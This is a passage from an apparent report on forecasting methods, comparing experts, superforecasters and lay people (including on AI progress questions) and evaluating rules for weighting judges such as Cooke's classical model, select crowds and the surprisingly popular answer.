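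Experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists in pairs on each question about progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The large disagreements were between individuals in the same profession. When asked whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics) by 2040, a quarter of experts gave a probability of at least 81 per cent and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. An organiser would gain little by weighting economists and computer scientists differently on such questions.

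Events may settle that question early. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported in November 2026 that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed to have found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the prize problems, while working with its Claude model. If mathematicians accept the proof, people may still disagree about how much credit the model deserves, especially because a proof of a more general result, found without AI, appeared the same day.

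In later waves, superforecasters are no longer the most cautious group on every question. The forecasts below come from three reports. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a wave in late 2025, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wave in April and May 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) covers a wave whose results appeared in February 2026. The first two rows concern software tasks, which the research organisation METR measures by how long they take a human expert. The third row concerns ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters.

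| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI will complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year AI will beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |

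Superforecasters also revised their views more than the other groups. In the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, panellists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the most important technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, to 7.89, the experts' by 0.20, to 8.06, and the public's by only 0.07, to 7.25. The superforecasters may respond to evidence more quickly, or their average may have risen more just because it started below the experts'.

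Many of LEAP's questions are about 2030 and 2040, so a full comparison of the groups' accuracy will take years. Early signs suggest that all the groups have underestimated progress again. On 8 May 2026, while the spring survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes 80 per cent of the time. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two groups' medians.

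In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. According to a comment under the institute's post, GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, and earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one alone. The forecast was too low, but two newly solved problems are a smaller advance than the jump in the percentage suggests.

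Reweighting the groups cannot remove a bias they all share. Giving the public more weight would have made it worse on the questions where the public expected the least. An organiser can correct it only from outside the panel, for example by showing members how far earlier forecasts fell short. She would have to watch for overcorrection, because the experts' colleagues in climate technology erred in the opposite direction.

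AI systems now compete with human forecasters too. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024 and that the systems might be copying market prices. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported on a contest with fresh human forecasts, in which ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

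### When the panel's opinion is the answer

One LEAP question led to a dispute about what its answers meant. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

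Readers objected that a predicted share of a vote is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is sure that exactly 30 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most of the others will choose "moderate". She answers 30 per cent, though she thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote. Another panellist thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 70 per cent chance that nobody will. If he gives his average expectation, he also answers 30 per cent. Similarly, an election candidate who is likely to get 55 per cent of the vote may have a 90 per cent chance of winning.

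The institute accepted the objection and changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One author defended the form of the question, saying that a later vote makes it possible to reward accurate answers about something too vague to measure directly. Readers also complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and no option described less progress. The author replied that a panellist who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match.

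The objection about probabilities seems right. The design also matters to anyone who uses the scores as weights, because when a vote settles the answer, the highest score goes to whoever best predicts colleagues' opinions. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence is similar. It defines the event as more than half the panel agreeing that a system can outperform leading professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost. Someone who knows how reluctant academics are to agree that a system has reached this level could score well without knowing much about AI. The median expert gives the event an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

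### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Tournaments work best for questions that resolve soon and have a clear answer, on which groups can be very reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

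Matching the average rate is only part of forecasting skill. If one chatbot update in ten causes a serious fault, a forecaster who says 10 per cent for every update will match the rate but won't help anyone decide which updates to stop. A Brier score rewards forecasters who also distinguish the dangerous updates from the safe ones, if the questions include both kinds.

Tournament organisers need questions that they can settle, and these aren't always the questions that matter most. Good Judgment complains that many ForecastBench questions concern things like sports records and financial data, while its clients ask about new political situations with little data behind them. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the problem affects any panel that weights its members by their tournament results. A person's record on share prices is weak evidence of how well she would predict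 a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers. The organiser could build a more relevant record by asking, for example, whether complaints to the developer will double within six months of a release.

The existential risk tournament was partly meant to test whether people who predict the next few years well hold distinctive views about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had all thought that catastrophe was unlikely, this would have been some reason to believe them. As it was, an organiser who weighted participants by their scores on the 38 resolved questions would have had no good reason to expect a better estimate of the risk of extinction.

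Estimates of such small probabilities can also depend heavily on the format in which people answer. In one of the institute's surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of other rare events for comparison. Asking more people wouldn't show which figure was closer to what they believe or to the truth.

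More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The institute plans to use the new results to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about the risks in later decades.

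## Experts and lay people predicting research results

Researchers can't score a forecast about 2030 until 2030, but they can get answers sooner by asking people to predict the result of a completed but unpublished study. Outsiders can't look up the result, and experts and lay people can answer exactly the same questions. However, most such studies concern human behaviour, which lay people also know something about.

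### Fifteen ways to make people press keys

DellaVigna and Pope ran the most detailed study of this kind, *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018. They recruited 9,861 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each a dollar to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with a point for each pair of presses. The workers were in 18 groups of about 550, whose instructions differed in only one paragraph. Some groups could earn a bonus, some earned money for the Red Cross, and one read a plea to try as hard as possible.

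The forecasters saw the average score under three treatments: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of one cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with ten cents. They then predicted the averages for the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope invited 314 academics, mostly behavioural economists and researchers in neighbouring fields, and 208 gave a full set of forecasts. Four other groups answered the same questions. The table shows how many points the forecasts were off by and how well they ranked the 15 treatments, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

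| Forecasters | Average individual's error | Error of the group's mean forecast | Average individual's ranking | Ranking by the group's mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academic experts | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 147 economics PhD students | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

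The experts' mean forecast was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few experts. The mean of five experts missed by 114 points on average, and the mean of 20 by 99.

The average expert predicted the results less accurately than someone would have by guessing 1,908, the mean of the three published scores, for all 15 treatments. That guess would have missed by 129 points, which is worse than five experts together, and it would not have shown which treatment works best.

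Individual undergraduates were less accurate than individual experts, but the average prediction of 20 undergraduates was off by 94 points, compared with 99 for 20 experts. This difference is too small to show that the students knew more, but the result does show that their extra error was mostly random, so averaging removed the experts' lead. The undergraduates attended the University of Chicago and Berkeley, so they may not resemble lay people in general.

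Averaging helped the online workers much less, because they shared a bias. A quarter of them put the overall level of effort at least 200 points too low, perhaps because the on-screen sliders started at the left. This bias barely affected their ranking of the treatments, which was more accurate than any other group's. An organiser who wants to know which of several warning labels works best could therefore ask online workers. To find out whether that label works well enough to justify its cost, she should ask the experts or correct the workers' forecasts with seed questions.

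### Credentials and a single seed question

Experts with stronger credentials weren't better forecasters. Full professors missed by about 16 points more than assistant professors, but that gap could easily be chance once DellaVigna and Pope adjusted for citations, field and experience with online workers. Highly cited academics were no more accurate than others, though they hadn't rushed the survey. Experts who had published on a treatment's topic predicted its result slightly less accurately, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about 9 points.

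The experts wrongly expected the most cited academics to predict results better than the rest, and PhD students to predict them worse. An organiser who chose forecasters by reputation would probably make the same mistake.

Accuracy on one simple question was more informative about how well people forecast the other treatments. One of the 15 treatments paid four cents per 100 points, and forecasters could estimate its result from the published scores for one cent and ten cents. Online workers who came 100 points closer on this question were about 31 points more accurate on the other treatments. The difference was 24 points for students and 10 for experts.

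DellaVigna and Pope used this question, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of each group. The average forecast of 20 online workers chosen this way was off by 81 points on the remaining treatments, compared with 101 for 20 unselected experts. The same procedure hardly improved the expert group's forecast, perhaps because there were few poor forecasters to remove. DellaVigna and Pope's statistical model classes 89 per cent of experts as a more accurate type of forecaster, but only 32 per cent of online workers. Seed questions are most useful when a group contains many poor judges.

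### Larger sets of studies

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) extends the evidence on expertise beyond the single key-pressing experiment. It analyses 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The forecasts came from more than 4,700 people, according to the Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that collected them. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the relevant field again made no difference. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. The non-academics were using a website for predicting social science results, so they probably knew more about research than most lay people.

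Representative samples of the public can do much worse. When 127 economists and 6,200 German households predicted the results of an experiment on education policy, the households were far less accurate about both average outcomes and treatment effects. Giving the households well-chosen reference figures and paying them for accuracy helped, but they remained much less accurate than the economists. This is good evidence against treating the Chicago and Berkeley students as representative of the public.

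Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) found no such lead among experts in practical politics. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, they asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues. These practitioners did no better than members of the public, as Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports, even though campaigns pay such people for advice on messages. The result doesn't show that the public is good at the task.

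Lay people can also help judge whether a published finding is real. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers gave 233 people without a PhD in psychology 27 well-known findings and asked which had held up when other researchers repeated the study. The participants were right 59 per cent of the time, or 67 per cent when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. If both answers were equally likely, this information would nearly double the log-odds weight of a lay vote, from 0.36 to 0.71. Briefing lay judges may therefore help an organiser more than recruiting more of them.

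Researchers betting on replications of many of the same findings did much better. The Living Library describes a prediction market in which traders gave all 13 studies that later replicated higher odds than the eight that didn't. But a market price pools many people's knowledge, while the 59 per cent is the accuracy of individual lay answers. Markets on other replications have performed poorly. Measuring how much a psychology degree helps would require lay and expert groups of equal size to judge the same findings.

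### Social scientists and social trends

Social scientists also study slower changes, such as those in political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (the Forecasting Collaborative) gave scientists past data on such trends and asked for monthly forecasts for the coming year. In the first of two tournaments, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. The outcomes had not yet happened, unlike in studies where people predict the results of finished experiments.

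On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as using the historical mean or extending a straight line. They only matched the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. This comparison may favour the public, like the one between the lay crowd's mean and the average butcher. A fairer test would combine the scientists' forecasts too.

Unlike the studies by DellaVigna and his co-authors, this one found that scientists with expertise in the domain were more accurate, as were interdisciplinary scientists and those who used simpler models or relied on past data. Specialists may know which features of a trend tend to persist, but that knowledge would be less useful for predicting how people respond to a new paragraph of instructions. These are correlations, and the specialists may have differed from the other entrants in other ways.

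### Why expertise adds so little

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions often work, such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed and found less disagreement than they expected. Both thought that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is predictable enough to learn from and the person has had a chance to learn it through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They considered medicine and firefighting fairly predictable, and long-term political events hardly predictable. Larrick and Feiler set out the same conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, citing earlier work by the psychologist James Shanteau.

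Behavioural scientists get little feedback on their predictions, because they seldom write down a forecast before a study and the result may arrive years later. They practise explaining results they already know, and an economist can be very good at that without being able to predict which treatment will work best. Similarly, a campaign consultant learns whether the candidate won, but rarely whether a particular message changed anyone's mind.

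Practice without feedback doesn't seem to help. Some of DellaVigna and Pope's online workers pressed the keys for ten minutes before forecasting, but were no more accurate than the workers who hadn't. On the prediction platform, a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than other people, but repeat forecasters in general weren't. The panel's members may have learned from their results, or they may have been better from the start. The feedback explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it by giving one group of experts regular feedback and another none.

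Noise in the results can also hide expertise. If half the variation in the measured effects of political messages came from chance differences in who took the survey, even forecasts that matched every true effect would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured effects, and smaller differences in skill would be hard to see. But noise explains very little of the experts' error in the key-pressing study, where the average for each treatment had a standard error of about 27 points and the 15 averages had a standard deviation of about 160.

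Experts may also believe too strongly in the effects studied in their field. DellaVigna and Pope's experts overestimated the scores for all four treatments that relied on a gift, a comparison with other workers, a ranking or a plea for effort. But those treatments also had the four lowest scores of the 15, and the experts' forecasts were generally too close to the middle, so cautious guessing would produce the same pattern. Their largest error was to expect a score of 1,657 from a bonus of one cent per 1,000 points, when the workers scored 1,883. This is better evidence, because behavioural economists know the idea that very low pay can discourage people and may have relied on it too much.

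Across the projects on the prediction platform, forecasters on average overestimated the effects of treatments. Researchers who mostly read about interventions that worked will tend to expect the next one to work too. Forecasters made a similar error about a randomised trial of whether language models from mid-2025 help people do laboratory work that could be relevant to biological weapons. The median forecast of the models' benefit was 27 per cent, but the result was 5 per cent, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. Virologists know which laboratory steps are difficult, but they may have had little chance to learn how much a chatbot helps beginners with them.

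Lay people also predict more nearly as well as experts when they can draw on their own experience, and anyone who has had a job knows something about what makes people work harder. Far fewer people could guess how a virus behaves in a culture dish, so the results for online workers are a poor guide to how well lay people would predict findings that depend on technical facts.

### Fields with faster feedback

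The pattern probably won't hold for work in which people quickly find out whether they were right. A butcher who estimates the weight of an ox can weigh the carcass the same day. DellaVigna and Pope cite research showing that taxi drivers make better decisions as they gain experience and that teachers improve over their first few years. They also caution that their own experts spent only minutes on an artificial task, and that experts might do better on questions about pricing or health insurance, where knowledge of economics or institutions matters more.

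The same person may have good feedback on one part of a question and almost none on another. A programmer who thinks a chatbot's code will fail can run it and see within minutes. A physician who marks a chatbot's advice as dangerous seldom learns what happened to the patient, so her years of experience are weak evidence that she can predict how often such advice leads to harm. But her knowledge that a feverish baby under three months old needs emergency care comes from medical research that followed many babies, so it doesn't depend on feedback from her own patients.

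## Tests of rules for setting weights

An organiser who wants to weight judges unequally needs information about them. This might be their credentials, their track record, or only how confident they are and what they expect others to say. Equal weighting requires none of this, so any other rule has to improve on it by enough to justify the effort of gathering the information.

### Credentials

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested how well experts' status predicts their accuracy. They ran six workshops for 123 people working in fields such as public health, biosecurity and ecology. The participants introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated how well they and each of the others would do on factual questions in their field. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed their answers and answered again.

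The participants largely agreed on who would do well. Their self-ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them, and peers gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But those ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Across the workshops, the correlation between status and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

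But each workshop had at most 25 people, so a modest relationship would have been hard to detect. Higher-status experts tended to be more accurate in four of the six workshops before discussion and in five afterwards. The average of the six correlations, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18 in both rounds. If that is the true figure, status accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and an organiser would lose little accuracy by ignoring it.

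Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as the best-regarded person's. This comparison favours the group because it uses the group's answers from after the discussion and the best-regarded person's from before it, and discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop.

A minimum standard may still be useful. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes 76 people who answered questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef. Accuracy did not clearly differ by title, employer or age, but people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better at judging how uncertain they should be. Nearly everyone in these studies had some relevant training, so the results don't show that training is useless. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own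 field better than lay people do.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to turn a track record into weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Organisers have used it for questions about volcanoes, nuclear safety and melting ice sheets, where experts have to give a range as well as a best guess. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets out the procedure:

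1. **Seed questions.** Each expert answers the real questions and a set of seed questions, usually ten or more. For each one she gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. She should think there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50 per cent chance that it is below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance that it is below the high one.
2. **Calibration score.** Her three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. The organiser counts how many fall into each interval. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have counts at least this far from the ideal.
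3. **Information score.** This is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with the span of all the experts' answers. It doesn't depend on whether she is right.
4. **Cut-off.** Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen level get no weight.
5. **Weights.** Everyone else gets a weight proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. The organiser uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

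The distance from the ideal counts on N seed questions is

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true answers in interval i and pᵢ is the share that should be there. The calibration score comes from comparing this number with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. For information, the usual formula is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where qᵢ is the share of the whole span that interval i covers. If answers could run from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 20, 40 and 70 scores 0.39, while one who gives 35, 40 and 50 scores 1.45.

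Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions:

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight with no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 50% |
| Bolder | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 46% |
| Overconfident | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 4% |

The overconfident expert has by far the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fall outside them when only one in ten should. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove him and split the weight 52 to 48 between the other two. A cut-off of 0.5 would give all the weight to the cautious expert. The organiser tries each possible cut-off and keeps the one whose combined forecast scores highest on the seed questions when its calibration and information scores are multiplied.

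Averaging experts' distributions can give a different result from averaging their best guesses. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533 because a few were very high, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200 even with equal weights.

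### How much performance weighting gains

Performance weights almost always do better than equal weights when both are tested on the seed questions used to set the performance weights. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that they did so in 32 of 33 studies. A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the result on the rest. When Colson and Cooke used 80 per cent of the questions to set the weights, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

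Performance weighting's lead came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, performance-weighted forecasts had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights; a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The ranges were narrow enough that the product of the two scores was still 63 per cent higher in a typical study. Narrower ranges are valuable to an organiser whose equally weighted panel says that between 1 and 90 per cent of users will follow some piece of advice. An organiser who cares most that the range contains the true answer has less reason to abandon equal weighting.

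The gain was also larger when the panel included an outstanding expert. The product rose by about 110 per cent in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and by about 20 per cent in the others.

Most of the improvement in single best estimates came from asking experts for ranges rather than from weighting the experts. In Cooke and colleagues' data, the error of the plain average of experts' middle values was typically 1.46 times that of the middle of their equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times that of the middle of their performance-weighted distributions. Equal weighting's error was thus about 13 per cent larger than performance weighting's. This difference may overstate the advantage of performance weighting, because the comparison held out no questions for testing.

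Researchers have disagreed for years about how to run the held-out test. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same method and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not across 40.

Cooke argues that tests that leave out one question are biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert always gives heads an 80 per cent chance and another always gives it 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as good, so the weighted forecast gives the missing tail a probability of 32 per cent instead of 50 per cent. If a head is left out instead, it also gets 32 per cent.

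He is right that the test exaggerates the harm. On a new toss, the lopsided weights would help as often as they hurt, and the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcome (68 or 32 per cent) would be about 47 per cent. But the example also shows how much one seed question can change the weights. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and the weights of seven of them ranged from zero to 100 per cent.

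Despite those swings, some experts are better calibrated than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel, so that each artificial "expert" had a random mixture of real people's answers. If skill didn't carry over from one question to the next, shuffling would change little. But the real panels' average calibration was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, when chance would produce two or three. Still, a dozen questions may not be enough to identify the best expert.

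Much of this evidence comes from Cooke, who invented the model. Bolger and Rowe evaluated the model in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), and a reply with the same title, published that year, objected that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, working without Cooke, tested the model on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. They concluded that performance weights can improve a panel's judgement but that there is "no a-priori guarantee of improvement".

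### Contribution weights and select crowds

David Budescu and Eva Chen use contribution weights to measure how much each judge adds to a group, which her own accuracy doesn't show. They compare the crowd's past errors with and without her.

Suppose three visitors guess the weight of an ox, and their guesses are 30 lb too high, 20 lb too high and 40 lb too low. The mean guess is about 3.3 lb too high, so its squared error is about 11.

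| Visitor's error | Mean error without this visitor | Squared error without this visitor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 lb | −10 lb | 100 | 89 |
| +20 lb | −5 lb | 25 | 14 |
| −40 lb | +25 lb | 625 | 614 |

The least accurate visitor contributes the most because his error offsets the others'. A rule based on individual accuracy would have given him the least weight. The result on one question could be luck, so the organiser averages contributions over many questions.

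*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes the method as dropping anyone whose average contribution is negative. The remaining judges get either equal weights or weights in proportion to their contributions. Equal weights are safer when there are few past questions. In the example, proportional weights would give the third visitor 86 per cent of the total, and the crowd's estimate would be off by 30 lb even on the question used to set the weights.

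A simpler approach, the select crowd of Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, averages only the judgements of the few judges with the best records. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman describe selecting part of the crowd as the most popular, and often the most effective, way to improve on the plain average.

To see why, imagine ten unbiased judges with unrelated errors. Five have a standard deviation of 10 and five have one of 30.

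| Rule | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One of the best judges alone | 100 |
| Average of all ten | 50 |
| Average of the five best | 20 |
| Ideal weights for all ten | 18 |
| Average of five, with one weak judge chosen by mistake | 52 |
| Average of five, with two weak judges chosen by mistake | 84 |

The organiser gets nearly all the benefit of ideal weights if she can tell the two groups apart, even without knowing how much they differ. Following a single top judge is worse than averaging everyone. Even one wrong choice cancels the gain from selection, so selection suits groups whose members differ greatly in skill, such as DellaVigna and Pope's online workers.

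### The surprisingly popular answer

None of these rules works for a panel with no track record. In 2017 Dražen Prelec and colleagues published a method that needs only one question, if each person also predicts how others will answer it.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose 65 per cent say yes. The people who say yes expect 90 per cent of others to agree with them. Those who say no expect 75 per cent to say yes, because they suspect that the question fools many people. The average prediction is that about 85 per cent will say yes (0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 75). Since only 65 per cent do, "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" is more popular, so the method picks "no".

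This works because people who are unsure of the truth predict a share of yes answers somewhere between the two possible shares. Suppose 95 per cent of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 per cent would if it weren't. The actual share will be one of those two figures, and the average prediction will fall between them. If the actual share is below the average prediction, Philadelphia isn't the capital.

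With nine such people, a majority vote would be right 17 per cent of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 88 per cent, so the method can correct a shared bias. It might have helped Shekar and colleagues' lay participants, who accepted 87 per cent of the low-accuracy chatbot answers. If they had expected 95 per cent of verdicts to be favourable, the method would have rejected those answers.

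The method needs some people who know the answer and also realise that others don't. If those who know the capital assume that nearly everyone does, and predict that only 10 per cent will say "yes", the average prediction falls to 62 per cent and the method wrongly picks "yes". It also can't help with a value question, because an opinion isn't more correct for being more common than people expected.

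Later methods apply the same idea to numbers. Asa Palley and Jack Soll published one in 2019. In its simplest version, judges give an estimate and also predict the average of everyone's estimates. The organiser subtracts the average prediction from the average estimate, then adds the difference to the average estimate. Suppose all the judges know that a chatbot drew 100 complaints last year, and each also has private evidence about this year that averages 140, the true figure. If they give equal weight to both, their estimates average 120. Each expects the others' private evidence to resemble her own estimate, so the predictions average 110, halfway between 100 and 120. The difference is 10, so the adjusted estimate is 130, which partly corrects for every judge having counted last year's figure.

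### Weighting by confidence

An easier method is to ask judges how sure they are and give more weight to the confident ones. This would be sensible if everyone reported accurate probabilities, and the log-odds formula would then give each judge's weight. A judge who is usually unsure but has seen this exact problem before could count for more on this question alone.

One version of the classical model does this by varying an expert's weight from question to question with the width of her range. Colson and Cooke found that it scored higher than fixed weights in 14 of 33 studies, though only on the questions used to set the weights. This version applies only to experts whose ranges have already proved realistic. Without that check, the overconfident expert in the earlier example would get 57 per cent of the weight for having the narrowest ranges, instead of 4 per cent or none.

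About three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data gave ranges that failed a standard statistical test of calibration. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters of research results tended to be less accurate. Self-rated expertise seems no better a guide than confidence, since Burgman and colleagues' participants rated themselves much as their peers did, and peers' ratings hardly predicted accuracy.

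Confidence is especially misleading on questions that fool most people. In the Philadelphia example, the people who say yes would be about 83 per cent sure and those who say no about 67 per cent sure, because those who say no know that they are in a minority. Weighting the votes by the log-odds of these figures raises the share for "yes", the wrong answer, from 65 to 81 per cent.

Forecasters' behaviour may be more informative than how sure they sound. Su and colleagues cite work by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in which people could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. The combined forecast was more accurate when it gave more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated often on the current question.

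### Why equal weighting is hard to beat

The ideal weights are never less accurate than equal ones, but an organiser has to estimate them from a limited number of past answers. Huang and colleagues explain that errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than weighting improves it.

For two unbiased experts whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the ideal weight on the first is

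w₁ = (1 − ρσ₁/σ₂) / (1 + (σ₁/σ₂)² − 2ρσ₁/σ₂)

If both standard deviations are 10 and the correlation is 0.8, each expert should get half the weight, and their average has a mean squared error of 90. But if the standard deviations estimated from past answers happen to be 9 and 11, the formula gives the first expert 96 per cent of the weight. The mean squared error rises to 98, barely better than the 100 from using one expert alone. A gap at least this large would appear by chance about 30 per cent of the time with ten seed questions and about 2 per cent of the time with fifty.

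The danger is greatest when experts are equally good and make similar mistakes, because the formula then turns small differences into large weights. Weighting also helps least in these cases.

Huang and colleagues devised a test of whether an organiser has enough data to abandon the plain average. She finds the combination of biases, variances and correlations most likely to have produced the judges' past answers, considering only combinations for which the plain average would be more accurate than the proposed weights. She then calculates the probability that this combination would produce data at least as extreme as hers. If it is below, say, 5 per cent, she can use the weights.

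In one illustration, one judge has a standard deviation of 1 and the other has one of 2, with a correlation of 0.2. Ideal weights would cut the mean squared error from 1.45 to 0.91. But after ten judgements from each, the test gave a probability of 34 per cent, so the organiser should keep the plain average. The test will sometimes reject good weights because it is designed to guard against bad ones.

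Simulations with five judges suggest how much data it takes. For four of the weighting methods, including the average of the top three and the theoretically ideal weights, the test had these results:

| Past judgements from each judge | Test approved weights that were better | Test approved weights that were worse |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 53% | 7.5% |
| 64 | 83% | 8.7% |
| 128 | 99% | 4.6% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 2.4% |

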